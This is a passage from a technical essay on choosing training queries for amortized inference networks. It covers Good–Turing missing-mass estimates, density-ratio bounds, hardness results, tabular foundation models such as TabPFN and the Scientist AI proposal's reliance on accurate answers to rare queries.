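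A designer may not know the probabilities, for instance when a simulator produces the queries. The Good–Turing estimator, which Good and Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher, needs only the sample. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it, the estimate is the fraction of draws whose value appears exactly once:

missing mass ≈ (number of values seen exactly once) / N

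This works because each draw can be treated as a new one and compared with the rest of the sample. Its value is missing from the rest if it appears only once, so the fraction of such draws estimates how often a new draw will have an unseen value. About 385,000 of the million masks appear exactly once, which gives the correct 39 percent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.62/N for any distribution, so a thousand draws are enough for a typical error of 0.025 or less.

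That is good accuracy for a large missing mass but not for a small one. If every value in a sample of a million appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, yet any particular query with a probability of one in ten million had a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass can guarantee a small relative error, even with unlimited data. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) adds that these results concern only the total, so they don't give the probability of each unseen event.

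When measurements are continuous, every simulated dataset is new, so the estimate is always 1. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimator to such data by counting a draw as new only if it lies more than a chosen distance from all the others. The designer then has to decide how close two datasets must be for training on one to help with the other.

The estimate also applies only to further draws from the same distribution. If users' queries come from a different distribution, the chance that a query is new could have any value.

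### From training loss to loss in use

A guarantee for a different distribution requires some limit on the difference. Write r(c) for the training probability of query c, d(c) for its deployment probability, and Δ(c) for the network's excess loss on it. Suppose no query is more than C times as likely in use as in training, so d(c) ≤ C · r(c). Because Δ(c) is never negative,

Σ_c d(c) · Δ(c) ≤ C · Σ_c r(c) · Δ(c)

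The average excess loss in use is therefore at most C times the average excess loss in training. With C = 1,000 and a training excess loss of 0.001 nats, the bound is 1 nat. This bound is useless for yes-or-no questions, since always answering 0.5 has an excess loss of at most 0.69 nats.

The bound can be almost exact. In the example with queries A and B, a network trained with 99 percent of the training weight on A had an average excess loss of 0.017 nats. If users ask A and B equally often, B is 50 times as common as in training, so the bound is about 0.86 nats. The actual excess loss was 0.845 nats, because nearly all the error was on B.

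C can be enormous in realistic cases. Suppose a user of a 100-variable network always knows the same two variables. If the training masks draw the number of observed variables uniformly, exactly that pair is observed in about one mask in 500,000, so C is about 500,000. Guaranteeing the user an excess loss of at most 0.01 nats would then require a training loss of 0.00000002 nats. With coin-flip masks, C would be about 10^30.

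A single rare query can make C huge even if users seldom ask it. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of bounds that are less sensitive to such queries. One of them replaces the largest ratio d(c)/r(c) with its average over deployment queries, A:

loss in use ≤ √( A · M · training loss )

M is the largest possible loss on any query. The log loss has no maximum, but a designer can cap it at, say, 5 nats by preventing the network from giving any answer a probability below 0.0067.

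For example, suppose one kind of query has a training probability of one in ten million but makes up one in a thousand queries in use, while the others keep their proportions. The largest ratio is 10,000, but the average is only 11. With a training loss of 0.001 nats, the simple bound gives 10 nats, which is worse than the cap, while the one based on the average gives 0.23. The true worst case is about 0.006 nats. Mansour and colleagues also prove that their bounds are nearly the best possible if nothing else is known, since some deployment distribution always concentrates on the network's errors. (Yu's bound for GFlowNets depends on the same kind of ratio.)

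If users ask anything with a training probability of zero, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### Mixtures of candidate distributions

A designer who has several guesses about what users will ask can train on a mixture of them. If candidate distribution r_i has weight w_i in the mixture r, then r(c) is at least w_i · r_i(c) for every query c, so the ratio r_i(c)/r(c) is at most 1/w_i. With ten equally weighted candidates and a training loss of 0.001 nats, the loss on users' queries is at most 0.01 nats if those queries follow any one of the candidates or any blend of them.

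Adding an unlikely candidate doesn't have to weaken the guarantees for the others much. A weight of 1 percent gives C = 100 for the new candidate and raises C for the others by about 1 percent. But the network must still reach a low loss on the larger mixture, which may take more capacity and training.

Mansour and colleagues study another option, which is to train a separate model on each candidate and combine their answers. Fixed weights can fail badly. Suppose one network is always right on queries with few facts and always wrong on those with many, and another is the reverse. Any fixed weighting of the two classifies half of an even blend wrongly. Their rule instead lets the weights depend on the query:

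q(c) = Σ_i λ_i · r_i(c) · q_i(c) / Σ_j λ_j · r_j(c)

where q_i is the answer of network i and the λs add up to 1. Each query's answer then comes mostly from networks that trained on similar queries. If every network has a loss of at most ε on its own candidate, the right choice of λ guarantees at most ε on a given blend, with no factor of ten. Mansour and colleagues also cite a proof that one slightly modified combination gets arbitrarily close to ε on every blend at once. But the proof shows only that such a combination exists. The rule also requires the probability of each query under each candidate, which is easy to compute for masks but often impossible for simulated data.

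Neither approach covers queries outside all the candidates. If one query in a hundred comes from outside and the loss cap is 5 nats, the limit for the ten-candidate mixture rises from 0.01 to 0.06 nats, of which the outside queries contribute 0.05.

### A universal distribution

The most ambitious response is to include every distribution that a computer program could define. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The universal distribution is

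m(x) = 2^(−K(x))

It favours objects with short descriptions. For any computable distribution P, up to a fixed constant factor,

P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P)) · m(x)

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. This is the earlier bound with C = 2^(K(P)). Someone who trained on queries from m would have a guarantee for every computable deployment distribution, without knowing which one was right.

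Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, prove that for any algorithm that always finishes, the average running time under m is of the same order as the worst-case running time. Quicksort, for example, sorts n items in time proportional to n log n on average if every order is equally likely. Its worst case is proportional to n² and typically occurs on lists that are already sorted or nearly so. These lists have short descriptions, so they are common under m, which makes the average proportional to n² too.

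The general proof uses the same idea. For each input length, "the first input on which the algorithm is slowest" is a short description of an input, so m gives that input a substantial probability. The average running time must then be at least a constant fraction of the worst case.

The argument also applies to a network's errors if a computer can find, by brute force, the query of each length with the highest excess loss. A low average loss under m would then imply a low loss on every query, up to a constant. In a related result, the survey *Average-Case Complexity* shows that if a fast algorithm errs on at most 1/n³ of inputs of length n under the universal distribution, some fast algorithm solves the problem on every input.

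This is the best theoretical case for a single training distribution that suits everyone, but it doesn't provide useful coverage in practice. No program can compute m exactly, only approximate it from below by running more and more programs for longer.

The constants are also far too large to be useful. If the shortest description of what users ask takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, C is around 10^301. In the argument about errors, the constant is larger still, because the program that finds the worst query must include a description of the network. Even if a 10,000-bit training program were enough to recreate the network, the constant would be about 10^3010.

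Using m does not make the space of queries smaller either. A query about 100 variables takes 200 bits to write down, and most such queries have no shorter description. Each of these has a probability under m of at most about 10^−60, roughly what it would have if all queries were equally likely. A million draws would still miss almost all of them.

Later work addresses the problem of computing m by limiting how long programs can run. Antunes and Fortnow's *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (2005) shows that a time-limited version can be sampled efficiently and still covers every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, if certain computational problems are as hard as researchers believe. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a variant whose coverage doesn't depend on this assumption. These results make the idea more realistic, but large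 constants remain.

Li and Vitanyi draw the practical lesson that real inputs tend to be simpler than uniformly random ones. A designer could apply this by giving extra weight to masks with short descriptions, such as "only the first ten variables are known", which coin flips over 100 variables would almost never produce.

### Queries that no small network can answer

Li and Vitanyi's theorem also implies that if the worst queries are too hard for any fast algorithm, then so is the average query under m. Probabilistic inference includes queries this hard.

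The main results concern Bayesian networks, which are dependency graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable, like the sprinkler example. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, and Huggins (2013) explains the proof in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A Bayesian network can encode a logical formula by treating each of the formula's variables as a coin flip and adding a final variable for whether the formula is true. The formula has a positive probability of being true only if some setting of its variables satisfies it. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard problem for which nobody expects a fast general algorithm.

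In 1993, Dagum and Luby proved that even approximating a conditional probability to within a fixed absolute error or a fixed factor is NP-hard. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this is true for any absolute error below 0.5.

Even a crude estimate is hard, as an example shows. Suppose there is a formula with 100 variables and a switch that is on with probability 0.5. An alarm sounds if the switch is on and the formula is true, or if the switch is off and 200 further coin flips all come up heads. Someone hears the alarm and asks whether the switch is on.

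| Can the formula be true? | Probability of alarm with switch on | Probability of alarm with switch off | Posterior probability that switch is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 2^−201 | 0 |
| Yes | At least 2^−101 | 2^−201 | Almost exactly 1 |

We can tell whether the formula can be true even from an answer that is off by 0.49. The problem is hard because the evidence is rare. Without the alarm as evidence, we could estimate a probability to within 0.01 by running the model about ten thousand times.

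Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, shows that computing a probability, which requires counting a formula's solutions, remains hard even for surprisingly simple formulas. For example, making every variable true always solves a formula without the word "not", but counting all its solutions is intractable. For most of the restricted classes Roth studied, even approximate counting is intractable. Huggins cites the 1996 version of this work for the result that estimating a conditional probability to within a fixed factor is as hard as exact counting, which researchers believe to be much harder than finding one solution.

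These results also limit amortized networks, which do a fixed amount of computation per answer. If networks whose size grew only as a power of the number of variables, such as n³, could answer every query like the one about the alarm to within 0.49, they would provide small circuits for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that such circuits exist. This argument depends only on the finished network, so longer training or different training queries would not change it.

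A network trained for one fixed model isn't exempt. A model can include a switch for each possible clause of a formula, such as "x or y or not z", so that users specify the formula through the evidence. With 100 variables and three per clause, there are about 1.3 million switches. If small circuits for NP don't exist, then as such models grow, any network of manageable size must give badly wrong answers to some queries. The training query distribution can influence which ones, but it can't eliminate them. (The results describe growth, so they don't say at what size a particular network starts to fail.)

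Some models are hard even on typical queries, not just on contrived worst-case questions that users may never ask. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) studies diffusion models that can generate samples quickly. It proves that if one-way functions exist, then in some cases every algorithm needs more than polynomial time to draw from the posterior given a measurement of a sample. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, and most of cryptography relies on them. A simulator based on a one-way function could produce unlimited training pairs with correct answers, and a network would still fail on most of them.

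Inference is much easier in some other models. Huggins describes an algorithm, published by Dagum and Luby in 1997, that gives fast approximate answers when a variable's probabilities don't vary too much with its causes. In the sprinkler example, the probability of dry grass ranges from 0.05 to 0.90, a ratio of 18. In the encoded formula, the final variable's probability is either 0 or 1, so the ratio is infinite. Near-certain rules are therefore a warning sign that inference may be harder than it would be with noisier relationships.

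### Learning a common mechanism

The most important objection to counting queries is that a network doesn't have to see every query if the answers share a mechanism, as Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue for query training. Their results on new masks partly support this, as do Ko and Domke's results on new pairings of prior and likelihood. The density-ratio bound doesn't account for such generalization, so actual losses can be far below it.

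The argument works only if one fast mechanism gives good answers to all the queries users will ask, and training finds that mechanism rather than a shortcut that works only on the training queries. For some models, the hardness results rule out a fast mechanism that answers every possible query well, so for the argument to hold, users' queries must come from an easier part of the space.

A shortcut can go unnoticed in a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, where each variable is equally likely to be true or false and agrees with its neighbour 99.9 percent of the time. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues note that belief propagation gives exact answers on a tree after as many rounds of messages as the longest path has steps, which is 99 here. A network that has the correct parameters but passes messages for only ten rounds ignores any evidence more than ten steps away.

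With coin-flip masks, only about one draw in a million leaves a variable in the middle of the chain with no evidence within ten steps. The average excess loss in training is below 0.0001 nats, so the network looks nearly perfect. But a user might know only the first variable and ask about the variable 50 steps along. The correct probability that the two agree is 0.95, but the network outputs 0.5, which gives an excess loss of 0.50 nats.

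The network has learned the right parameters, and this query is easy for a network with more rounds. The failure went unnoticed because distant evidence almost never mattered under the training masks. Drawing the number of observed variables uniformly would expose the failure, since about one example in a hundred would then have exactly one observed variable.

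## Matching synthetic questions to the questions asked in use

If the designer of the ten-round network had known that its user would have only distant evidence, they could have trained it on more queries of that kind. Designers can bring training closer to real use by reweighting the training queries, mixing in queries logged from users, or training further on real cases.

### Weighting queries by how often users ask them

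Let r(c) again be the training probability of query c, and d(c) its probability in use. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training query by w(c) = d(c)/r(c), which turns the training average into the average loss in use:

Σ_c r(c) · w(c) · ℓ_φ(c) = Σ_c d(c) · ℓ_φ(c)

The weight depends only on the query, so the correct answer to each query stays the same. In the earlier example, query A made up 99 percent of the training queries but only half of those in use. Weighting would move the network's shared answer from 0.892 to 0.5 and more than halve its average excess loss in use.

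As with SNPE-B, the disadvantage is noise from a few heavily weighted queries. The effective sample size measures the cost:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose a designer has 100,000 training queries, of which 1,000 are of kind B and the rest of kind A.

| Share of B in use | Weight on each A | Weight on each B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 10 | 55,000 |
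| 50% | 0.51 | 50 | 3,960 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 90 | 1,234 |

In the last row, the network learns almost entirely from the 1,000 examples of B and very little from the other 99,000. Weighting can't add information about B. If training contains no examples of B, no weight helps, and the density-ratio bound fails because the ratio is infinite.

A designer who can still generate questions should therefore generate more of kind B instead of weighting the existing ones. Weights are more useful for a fixed collection, such as finished simulations or old records. Mixing in logged queries also keeps the weights small. If half of the training queries come from a representative log and half from the original distribution, no weight exceeds 2. The original half still covers queries missing from the log.

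Because d(c) isn't known exactly, the ratio can be estimated by training a classifier to tell logged queries from an equal number of training queries, then using its odds that a query was logged as the weight. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999, so a small classifier error can change a weight tenfold. Capping the weights reduces the noise but leaves training somewhat closer to the original distribution.

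Logged queries also don't come with answers. The designer of a network trained on simulations has to either adjust the simulator until it produces similar questions, obtain the true answers, or use a loss that doesn't need answers.

### Where the synthetic tables come from

Designers of tabular prior-fitted networks have tried both adjusting the simulator and training on real answers. In these networks, a query is a whole table. Some rows have labels, such as past patients with their diagnoses, and the network predicts the label of a new row. The training loss is

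L(θ) = E_{φ ~ p(φ)} E_{(D, x*, y*) ~ φ} [ −log q_θ(y* | x*, D) ]

where φ is a process that generates tables, D is the set of labelled rows, and x* and y* are the new row and its label. The ideal answer averages the predictions of every possible process, weighted by how well each explains the labelled rows.

TabPFN introduced this approach. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, the 2025 *Nature* paper on its second version, generates tables from structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and some noise.

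1. Draw general settings, such as the number of rows and features and the difficulty.
2. Draw a random graph that shows which variables influence which.
3. Give each variable a random function of its causes, and pass random noise through the graph to fill in the rows.
4. Choose some variables as features and another as the target, converting numbers to categories where necessary.

For example, a generator might draw z1 at random, set z2 to 1 whenever z1 exceeds 0.5, and set z3 to 2·z1 − z2 plus noise. If it uses z1 and z3 as features and z2 as the target, z1 is a cause of the target and z3 is partly an effect of it. The network receives only the rows and must infer the relationship from the labelled ones.

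The *Nature* paper argues for synthetic tables because public ones raise privacy and copyright problems, are limited in number, and might include the test data.

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a recent generator of this kind, which removes cells from half of its tables. In some tables, whether a cell is removed depends on its value. The network also receives the pattern of missing cells, so it can learn to treat a missing cell as evidence, unlike a network trained with independent masks. The larger open model, trained without any real tables, ranked fourth of 109 entries on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 real datasets. The company, which develops these models commercially, still cautions that accuracy on a real table depends on how closely that table resembles the synthetic ones.

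### Making the tables more realistic

In earlier sections, a change in the prior was an error to correct because the researcher had a particular prior in mind. With tables, hardly anyone has a prior over all possible generating processes, and the most useful prior would reflect the tables people have. Making the generator's tables more like real ones can therefore improve the target as well as the weights.

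Developers mostly match synthetic questions to real ones by looking for kinds of table that the current model performs poorly on. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) adds rapid oscillations to the synthetic training data because the previous version handled them badly. It also adds spatial patterns, variables that change over time, and tasks in which the new rows come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) adds more realistic tables with many features, categorical columns with many values, and new rows from an unfamiliar group, such as another hospital.

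TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark built around such difficult cases. But conventional neural networks, tuned and combined separately for each dataset, still did better on grouped, time-ordered and very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped and time-ordered tables with up to 100,000 rows. These results don't show how much the new tables helped, since Prior Labs also doubled the model's width and changed how it encodes each cell.

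*Shaping the Prior* separates these effects by training the same small network on 40,000 tables from each of several generators. These are the average AUC scores on real classification tasks.

| Generator | TabArena (21 tasks) | OpenML-CC18 (31 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Basic mechanisms | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic, with distribution shift | 0.801 | 0.781 |
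| Basic, with strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Basic and mixed mechanisms | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic and mixed, with strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Everything, with a curriculum | 0.819 | 0.825 |

The basic generator uses one type of function per table, such as decision trees or small neural networks, while mixed mechanisms combine several types within a table. "Realism" adds skewed columns, outliers, missing cells and wrong labels.

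The choice of generator clearly matters a lot, but realism helped only when the mechanisms were basic. Once the generator also included mixed mechanisms, adding realism made almost no difference on TabArena and reduced the score on OpenML-CC18. The paper suggests that 40,000 tables were too few for the network to learn so much variety. That is plausible, since TabPFN v2 was trained on more than 100 million, but it is still unclear how much realism would help at full scale.

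The same paper measured how closely two of the generators matched four real datasets. TabICLv2's generator was closer in the values of individual columns on all four, while the full generator was closer in the correlations between columns. The full generator was better on a combined score by at most 0.014, although the networks' AUC scores differed by 0.028 and 0.101. Relationships between columns may matter more than the values of individual columns, or the score may not measure whatever caused the difference in AUC. Either way, a designer can't rely on such a score alone to choose a generator.

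A good average rank doesn't guarantee a good match in a particular field either. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the synthetic tables and real lending data can harm accuracy and calibration, and treats transfer to lending as something to test. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports in its title that the newer models had no clear advantage.

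### Further training on real tables

Real tables come with known labels, so a designer can train a network on them directly by hiding some labels and having the network predict them. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites TabDPT as evidence that training on real tables at large scale can be competitive. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) instead continued training TabPFN v2 on 71 real tables from the data-sharing sites OpenML and Kaggle.

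Each of the 20,000 training steps used one table, with 60 percent of the sampled rows as labelled examples and 40 percent as questions. Each table therefore appeared about 280 times on average. To limit forgetting, Garg and colleagues used a very low learning rate and added a penalty for moving the network's parameters w away from their starting values w⁰:

Ω(w) = (α/2) · ‖w − w⁰‖², with α = 0.003

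On 29 other datasets, the average normalized AUC rose from 0.954 to 0.976. Like Peroni and colleagues' scores, these are rescaled, so the improvement in ordinary AUC could be much smaller.

The choice of real tables mattered too.

| Source of further training | Typical table | Change in normalized AUC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenML only | 10,000–100,000 rows | +0.019 |
| Kaggle only | 10,000–100,000 rows | +0.015 |
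| OpenML and Kaggle | 10,000–100,000 rows | +0.022 |
| GitTables (658 tables) | About 1,000 rows | Smaller increase |
| CommonCrawl (about 97,000 tables) | About 100 rows | Decrease |

Training on far more real tables gave a worse result when the tables were tiny, so using real tables isn't enough on its own. Garg and colleagues also found larger gains when they gave the network more rows at once, up to 20,000. TabPFN v2 had trained on synthetic tables with only 2,048 rows. Some of the benefit may therefore come from longer tables rather than more realistic ones, and the main experiments don't include equally long synthetic tables as a control.

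According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), further training on real data also improved the next version. But TabPFN-3, which was trained only on synthetic tables, later beat a tuned ensemble of that improved model by 72 Elo points on TabArena. Elo ratings are based on pairwise wins, and under the usual formula a 72-point lead means winning about 60 percent of comparisons. Real data thus helped a given model, but developers have since achieved more by changing the architecture and the synthetic tables together.

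### Learning from observations without answers

For many scientific models, nobody will ever know the true parameters behind a real measurement. Self-consistency training, which Mishra and colleagues applied to a series of real datasets, can still use the measurement. The prior times the likelihood, divided by the true posterior, equals p(x) for every θ. If the result varies with θ when the network's answer replaces the true posterior, that answer is wrong. Here is the calculation for wet grass, with a network that always gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.2.

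| Sprinkler | Prior × likelihood | Divided by correct posterior | Divided by network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.184 | 0.184/0.354 = 0.52 | 0.184/0.2 = 0.92 |
| off | 0.336 | 0.336/0.646 = 0.52 | 0.336/0.8 = 0.42 |

The ratio's two values, 0.92 and 0.42, differ, which shows that the network's answer is wrong even though nobody knows whether the sprinkler was on. The loss is the variance of the ratio's logarithm, which is 0.098 here if the values of θ are sampled from the network's own answer. Training on this loss moves the network's answer towards 0.354. Adding real observations to the training questions in this way does not change the target.

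Drawing θ from the network's current answer can hide a missing explanation, as happened with the GFlowNet that never produced object C. The ratio can be constant across every value the network proposes even though most of the posterior probability lies elsewhere. The method also can't correct for a faulty simulator, because its target is still the posterior under the assumed model.

The method is particularly relevant to model comparison, which requires accurate calculations even for models that fit the data badly. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues (2025) tested two models of ten-dimensional data, one centred on −2 in every dimension and the other on +2. The centres are about nine standard deviations apart, so simulations from one model almost never produce data typical of the other.

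The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the data. Without self-consistency training, estimates of it based on posterior networks were extremely inaccurate. Adding unlabelled data centred on −6 improved the estimates for data between −10 and −2. Adding unlabelled data centred on −6, −2 and 2 gave the best estimates over the whole range, although errors remained at the far positive end, where no unlabelled data had been added.

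In a later paper with the same title, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how far the benefit extends. They trained a network with a prior centred on 0 and 32 unlabelled datasets centred on 5. Its estimates of the data's probability under the model were nearly perfect for test data centred on 5 and had a small error at 8. In a second test, where the training data were shifted by 3, the method improved the Bayes factors at a shift of 6 but left a noticeable bias. So training on a few real datasets can improve estimates for similar datasets and, to a lesser extent, for more extreme ones.

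Results were much less consistent when the likelihood was unknown and a second network had to learn it. The two networks can agree and both be wrong. To reduce this risk, Kucharský and colleagues apply the self-consistency loss to only one of them. Training the likelihood network on a wider range of parameters also helped in some tests.

When real datasets arrive one after another, Mishra and colleagues start with ordinary simulations because the self-consistency loss is unstable while the network's answers are still poor. Once their store of earlier observations is full, they group similar ones and keep one representative of each group. A user who cares only about the latest dataset can skip the store and train on that dataset alone, which gave accurate answers in their tests. The method needs a network that can compute its own density quickly, so it is less practical for diffusion models.

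### Questions about the news

The answers to some questions become known with time, so news articles could supply training questions for a language model that forecasts events. For example, a designer could take an article published in June, write a question that it answers, and use that question to train a model whose other training text ends in May.

Newspapers are more likely to report events that happened than events that didn't. Suppose there are 1,000 possible events, each with a probability of 0.1, and articles mention 90 percent of those that occur but only 5 percent of those that don't.

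| Outcome | Events | Events that appear in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 100 | 90 |
| Did not occur | 900 | 45 |

A model trained on questions from these articles would learn to answer 0.67 instead of 0.1. This is the same error as choosing a mask according to the value it hides. To avoid it, the designer can write questions from articles published before the outcome, keep every question regardless of the outcome, and wait for the answers. But then a question about a decision due in three months can't be used for three months.

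News questions may also differ from what people ask an assistant. These examples show how requests vary in whether anyone can later check an answer:

| Request | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut its interest rate in March? | An announcement on a known date |
| Does this patient have pneumonia? | A later test, if someone records the result |
| Why did sales fall last year? | Often nothing that anyone will observe |
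| Make this email more polite | Nothing, since there is no fact to predict |

Questions generated from news mostly resemble the first row. They also concern public events, whereas a user may ask about their own health or work, which newspapers rarely cover. A designer could count logged requests by topic and type, then weight the training questions to match. But if the training set contains only questions that the news can settle, weighting can't add the missing kinds. Good scores on questions about interest rates would be weak evidence that the network can explain why a user's sales are falling.

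### Leakage and privacy

Real training data may include the test questions or their answers. Garg and colleagues trained only on tables with more than 10,000 rows, because all their test datasets were smaller. They also compared names, shapes and column headings, searched for identical rows and columns, and checked by hand whether any two tables had a common source.

Synthetic tables can leak answers too. If a generator rescales a column using the rows whose labels the network must predict, it can give the network information that no user would have. *Shaping the Prior* avoids this by calculating all such statistics from the labelled rows alone.

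A less obvious kind of leakage happens when developers adjust a generator after seeing benchmark results. Earlier models had struggled with grouped, wide and high-cardinality tables on BeyondArena. Prior Labs then added such tables to its generator and reported improvements on the same benchmark. No test rows entered training, and the improvements may well help users with similar data. But they are weaker evidence of how the model handles difficulties that the benchmark doesn't include.

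Privacy limits how closely a designer can match real use. A hospital may not be allowed to share its records or keep them for later training. Mishra and colleagues' penalty on parameter changes avoids storing old records, but it lost most of the benefit in their regression test. A designer could also adjust the generator using only summaries, such as the number of columns and the fraction of missing cells. This reveals less about individuals but leaves out relationships in the data that may matter more.

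### Drift and feedback

Even a perfect match becomes outdated when users' questions change. If a network trained for 90 percent A questions later receives A and B equally often, its average excess loss more than quadruples.

A designer can monitor whether the questions asked in use are changing by training a classifier to tell this month's questions from last month's. If the classifier does better than chance, the questions have changed. The classifier can't detect a change in the correct answers, such as when the same symptoms begin to indicate a new disease. The designer needs recent outcomes to detect that.

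A generator can also simulate change over time. *TabICLv2* describes an earlier model, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, whose generator gradually alters the functions that produce each table. The network can then learn to extrapolate a trend from the labelled rows, but only if the change resembles the kinds that were simulated.

Past answers can also influence later questions. Suppose users ask about two topics equally often, but the network answers one of them badly, so questions on that topic fall by 20 percent in each round of retraining. After five rounds, the topic's share of the question log falls from 50 to 25 percent. A designer who matched training to the log would give the topic half as much training as before, even though users still need those answers just as much. Reserving a fixed part of training for the original distribution of questions would limit this decline.

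Decisions based on the answers can also determine which outcomes are recorded. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. If approval depended only on information in the application, the bank could weight each approved case by one divided by its probability of approval. An approved applicant who had a one-in-ten chance of approval would count ten times. But this weighting fails if loan officers also relied on impressions they didn't write down, and it can't recover outcomes for applicants the bank always refuses.

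## Training questions in the Scientist AI proposal

Matching training questions to real use is easiest when users ask about a limited subject, such as loans or patients. But the Scientist AI proposal calls for a network that can estimate the probability of almost any statement in ordinary language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the network as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. The network would have no goals and would only explain data and answer questions. People could use its answers for research or to check what other AI systems do.

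LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of a safety check. (LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design.) A user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the network estimates a 55 percent probability. Before releasing this answer, the surrounding software queries the network for the probability that the release would cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. The estimate is 30 percent, so the software withholds the answer. If the network had wrongly estimated 0.01 percent, the software would probably have released it. The check therefore depends on accurate answers to questions that may never have come up before.

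### Simulating questions from a world model

The 2025 design has a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the data, each with probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. Every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior, so simpler theories have higher priors. The inference machine is an amortized inference network that answers questions by averaging over the theories.

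The world model can also supply the training questions. Each sample from it describes a small piece of a causal model, with a few statements, their truth values and the causal links between them. For example, a sample might contain rain, no sprinkler and wet grass, with rain and the sprinkler as causes of wet grass. Hiding whether it rained turns the sample into a question with a known answer. Bengio and colleagues think the inference machine could in principle learn from such simulations alone, although designers could add real data.

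The Scientist AI proposal compares training an inference network with learning to play Go. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules, and these games were more varied than those of human experts. According to the proposal, a world model should likewise generate rare, high-risk situations that real data lack.

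AlphaGo's programmers knew the exact rules of the game, whereas a learned world model may leave out whatever makes a rare situation dangerous. The inference machine would then train on samples that confirm the model's own mistakes, as in wake-sleep training. Even with a correct world model, ordinary sampling seldom produces rare situations, so a designer would have to generate more of them on purpose, without changing the probabilities of their hidden causes.

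Bengio and colleagues also claim that computation, rather than data, limits how far the inference machine can improve. This is true of the gap between the network's answer and the posterior. Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten, and every possible bias was equally likely beforehand. More training on simulated coins brings the network's answer closer to the posterior probability of heads on the next toss, which is 0.67, but provides no further information about the coin. The 2025 paper uses the term "computational uncertainty" for the error that more computation could remove.

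The inference machine can also affect its own training questions. Calculating how well a theory explains the data often requires intractable sums, so the world model may rely on the inference machine to estimate them. Theories that require more computation for inference then tend to get too little weight. Bengio and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it favours usable approximations, such as chemical theories instead of the equations of quantum physics for large molecules. However, if the inference machine underestimates how well a correct theory explains the data, the world model will generate fewer questions from that theory.

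The world model can also miss good theories altogether, just as a GFlowNet can miss objects with high rewards. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it every existing scientific theory as a candidate, which would keep it from overlooking known theories, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees it will find unknown ones. They also accept that a network with finite resources can't answer every query as accurately as possible, and propose improving its answers with extra reasoning at run time.

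### A loss on every query

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements more formally. Its network, the Predictor, takes a context x and a statement y and outputs a probability Q(y | x). The target is P_n(y | x), the posterior given n training records. The allowed queries are pairs of x and y up to a fixed length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

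A length limit still leaves a huge number of queries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

strings of 20 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but if only one in 10^50 were a meaningful statement, there would still be 10^44 of them. A training run with 10^15 different queries would cover one in 10^29.

Requirement 3.34 concerns the training objective J, which can't be negative. It must satisfy

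J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = P_n(y | x) for every allowed query

In their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues write J as the average loss over queries drawn from a training distribution π. For the posterior to be the only minimum of J, π must give every query nonzero probability.

Even with full coverage, training would almost certainly never draw a query with a probability of 10^−94, and an error on it would add far too little to the average loss for anyone to notice.

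Requirement 5.17 gives more protection to questions about harm by setting a minimum for their total probability under π. If this minimum is 10 percent, the average excess loss on these questions is at most ten times the overall average, provided they appear in the safety check in the same relative proportions as in training. But a check on one chatbot might need only a tiny part of this set, and the requirement doesn't ensure that this part gets much training.

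### The Explainer

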